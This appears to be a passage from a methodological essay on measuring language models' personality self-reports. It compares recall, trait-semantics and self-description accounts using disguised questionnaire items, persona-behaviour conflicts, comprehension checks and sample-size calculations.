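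A score can change in translation for reasons other than lost memory. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* also lists translation problems and cultural differences that the models represent. A question in Arabic might lead a model to answer as an Arabic speaker would, which would change the persona as well as the wording. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) separates language from persona by varying the language of a ten-item inventory (English or Korean) independently of the nationality that GPT-4 had to simulate. The same design could be adapted to an unprompted model by fixing the persona and changing only the language. Even then, an unchanged score would show only that the model had understood both versions.

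### What each account predicts

The toy formula makes the problem with disguise easier to see. Let p be the proportion of attempts in which a model understands a disguised item, and suppose that it answers 3 whenever it fails. Its average answer is then

answer = 3 + 2 × p × loading × level

where the level is the persona's on the trait-semantics account and the behaviour's on the self-description account. If both levels are 0.5, the loading is 0.9 and p is 0.8, both accounts predict 3.72. A harder disguise lowers p and moves both predictions towards 3 together. No choice of p can separate them.

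The table compares the predictions with those of simple recall.

| Item | Recall | Trait-semantics account | Self-description account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | may lose the stored rating | same answer | same answer |
| New but transparent | has no stored rating | answer fits the persona | answer fits the behaviour |
| Cue-reduced | has no stored rating | fits the persona if the model understands the item | fits the behaviour if the model understands the item |
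| Invented word, defined | has no stored rating | fits the persona if the model applies the definition | fits the behaviour if the model applies the definition |
| Published item in cipher | returns the stored rating after decoding | same answer after decoding | same answer after decoding |
| Persona and behaviour disagree | follows neither | follows the persona | follows the behaviour |

New items therefore test whether a model relies on memory, and disguised items test how much it depends on surface wording. For an ordinary assistant whose persona resembles its conduct, the same score fits both the persona and the behaviour. Only the items in the last row distinguish answers based on what the items mean from answers based on self-description.

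### Setting persona against behaviour

A suitable item for the chatty model that researchers retrained to write curtly would be "My replies usually run to several paragraphs". The item is plain, and it doesn't matter much if the model has seen a similar one, because a model answering from its reputation will agree and one whose answer depends on its behaviour will disagree.

Existing models may also provide such conflicts. Contreras found that Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model (0.32 standard deviations below), while people rated its replies as far more guarded than average (1.92 above). Its answers evidently didn't follow its behaviour on that trait. But nobody measured its reputation, so its answers may not have followed its persona either.

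Researchers can measure reputation by asking other models about the named model, since their only information about its behaviour comes from the text they were trained on. That text may not cover a recent release, in which case they will probably describe assistants in general. Researchers therefore need to choose well-known models or create the reputation themselves, for example by training a model on documents that describe it as talkative, as in the Pangolin experiment.

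A full experiment would cross this conflict with disguise. Suppose two versions of a model share a persona with an extraversion of 0.5. One version's behaviour is also at 0.5, while training on curt replies has lowered the other's to −0.5. Each version rates "is talkative" and a new item containing an invented word, which it understands in 80% of attempts. Both items have a loading of 0.9. For the recall account, suppose the model has stored an average of 4.2 from published chatbot profiles and answers 3 when it has nothing stored. These scores are invented, but they show the pattern each account predicts.

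| Item and model | Recall | Trait-semantics account | Self-description account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable item, persona and behaviour agree | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Recognisable item, persona and behaviour conflict | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Disguised item, persona and behaviour agree | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Disguised item, persona and behaviour conflict | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

If the model is describing itself, the conflict lowers its answer to the recognisable item by 1.8 points. On the other two accounts, the conflict does not lower that answer. Disguising the item has a large effect only on the recall account.

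Crossing the two is still worthwhile, because a model might answer differently when it recognises the trait. Suppose the weight of behaviour, w in the earlier mixture formula, is 0.1 for the recognisable item, which prompts the model to present the persona, and 0.6 for the disguised item, which doesn't. The conflict would lower the answer to the recognisable item by 0.18 points and the answer to the disguised item by 0.86. A researcher who used only recognisable items would conclude that the model hardly describes itself at all.

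After Song and colleagues rewrote the items, the models' questionnaire profiles agreed better on average with the probabilities the models gave to real replies. This may be a sign that disguise made the models rely more on their own tendencies, but agreement could also have improved just because the rewritten items sounded less flattering.

Training on curt replies may still change the persona along with the behaviour. Documents meant to change only the reputation may also change the replies, so researchers would have to measure reply length after both kinds of training.

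### Asking about somebody else

Training on curt replies could also change how a model uses the rating scale, or how much talking it rates as talkative. To check, researchers can ask the same question about "a typical assistant" and about another named model. Suppose the retrained model's rating of itself falls by 1.8 points. If its rating of the other model falls by only 0.1, most of the change is specific to its self-rating, but if that rating falls by 1.7, hardly any of the change is.

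The typical assistant is the less reliable comparison, because a model may use itself as its example of one. People do something similar when they assume others share their habits. Using a named model with a well-documented style partly avoids this problem, although the retrained model may know little about that model. In the closest existing comparisons, Plisiecki and colleagues had models answer as a typical human, and Blandfort and Pawar asked models about AI agents in general. Neither group disguised its questions.

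### Did the model understand the item?

A model that can't decode an item may give it a 3, and so may a model that is neither talkative nor quiet. Balanced keying doesn't expose the difference. Using the formula from Meyer and colleagues, researchers can estimate a respondent's trait and lean from the average answers to forward-keyed items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R):

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

lean = (F + R)/2 − 3

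A model that answers 3 to every item because it understands none of them gets a trait score of 3 and a lean of 0, the same as an unbiased respondent with an average personality.

Researchers can solve much of this with a comprehension check. After the model rates an item, they can ask it to restate the item in plain English, as Arias et al. asked people what they had taken "gavagai" to mean. Asking before the rating would undo the disguise. If a disguised item averages 3.54 and the model restates it correctly in 60% of attempts, its estimated average rating when it understands the item is 3 + 0.54/0.6 = 3.9. This estimate assumes that every failed attempt produces a 3, so researchers should also look at the ratings from successful attempts alone. They should count refusals separately and never score them as 3s.

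Cue-reduced items also need to be tested with people, to show that they still measure the same trait. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Administration of the Same Questionnaire* (2023), for example, a language model wrote variants of eight questions about depression, and people answered them in three study conditions. Their scores correlated at 0.80 or more with a separate depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, in every condition, and the items behaved almost identically across conditions. But those variants were meant to keep people interested, and hiding the topic is a bigger change. For a rewritten extraversion scale, researchers would want to know whether people who score high on the original also score high on the new version, and whether both predict how much people talk.

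The two versions should also describe a person equally favorably. Someone who "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say" may seem tiresome, so a model that tends to give flattering answers might rate this item lower than "is talkative". Okada and colleagues matched statements about different traits on desirability, and the same procedure could match each original item with its rewrite.

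### How many models would it take?

Much of the existing evidence comes from comparing models with one another, and there are rarely enough of them. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With 25 models and a correlation of 0.40, z is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.213. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.006 to 0.842, which converts back to correlations from about 0.01 to 0.69. So the true relationship could be almost nothing or very strong. For verbosity, where these were the actual figures, Contreras used a method that resamples the models and got an even wider interval, from −0.18 to 0.70.

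Detecting a true correlation of 0.30 takes far more models. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3

With r = 0.30, z is 0.310 and the required n is about 85 models. Even 85 may be too few, because models from the same developer resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

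Asking each model the same items more often reduces noise, though it doesn't make up for having too few models. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025) reports standard deviations above 0.4 points on five-point scales even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 30 answers has a standard error of about 0.07. Answers to questions adapted for language models were no more stable in that paper, and letting models reason step by step usually made their answers more variable. Since a cipher encourages such reasoning, researchers should allow the same amount for the plain items. Otherwise they could mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of the disguise.

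Researchers would also need to measure behaviour repeatedly, in conversations separate from the questionnaire. If the true correlation between self-reports and behaviour is 0.50, but the behaviour ratings have a reliability of only 0.31, as they did for verbosity in Contreras's study, the expected correlation falls to 0.50 × √0.31 = 0.28. Detecting it takes about 99 models. Four times as many ratings per model would raise the reliability to about 0.64 by the standard formula, and 47 models would then be enough.

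A comparison of existing models also has to separate the effects of behaviour and reputation, which are usually correlated. If the correlation across models is 0.8, estimating the separate effect of behaviour to a given precision takes 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times as many models as it would if the two were uncorrelated. Choosing models whose reputation doesn't match their behaviour reduces the number of models needed.

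Retraining is more efficient because researchers can compare each model before and after. Suppose w is one third, so that training on curt replies lowers the rating of "is talkative" by 0.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across models. Testing about 20 retrained models would then give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. They would need to be 20 different models, because 20 copies of one model trained on the same replies would show only how that model responds.
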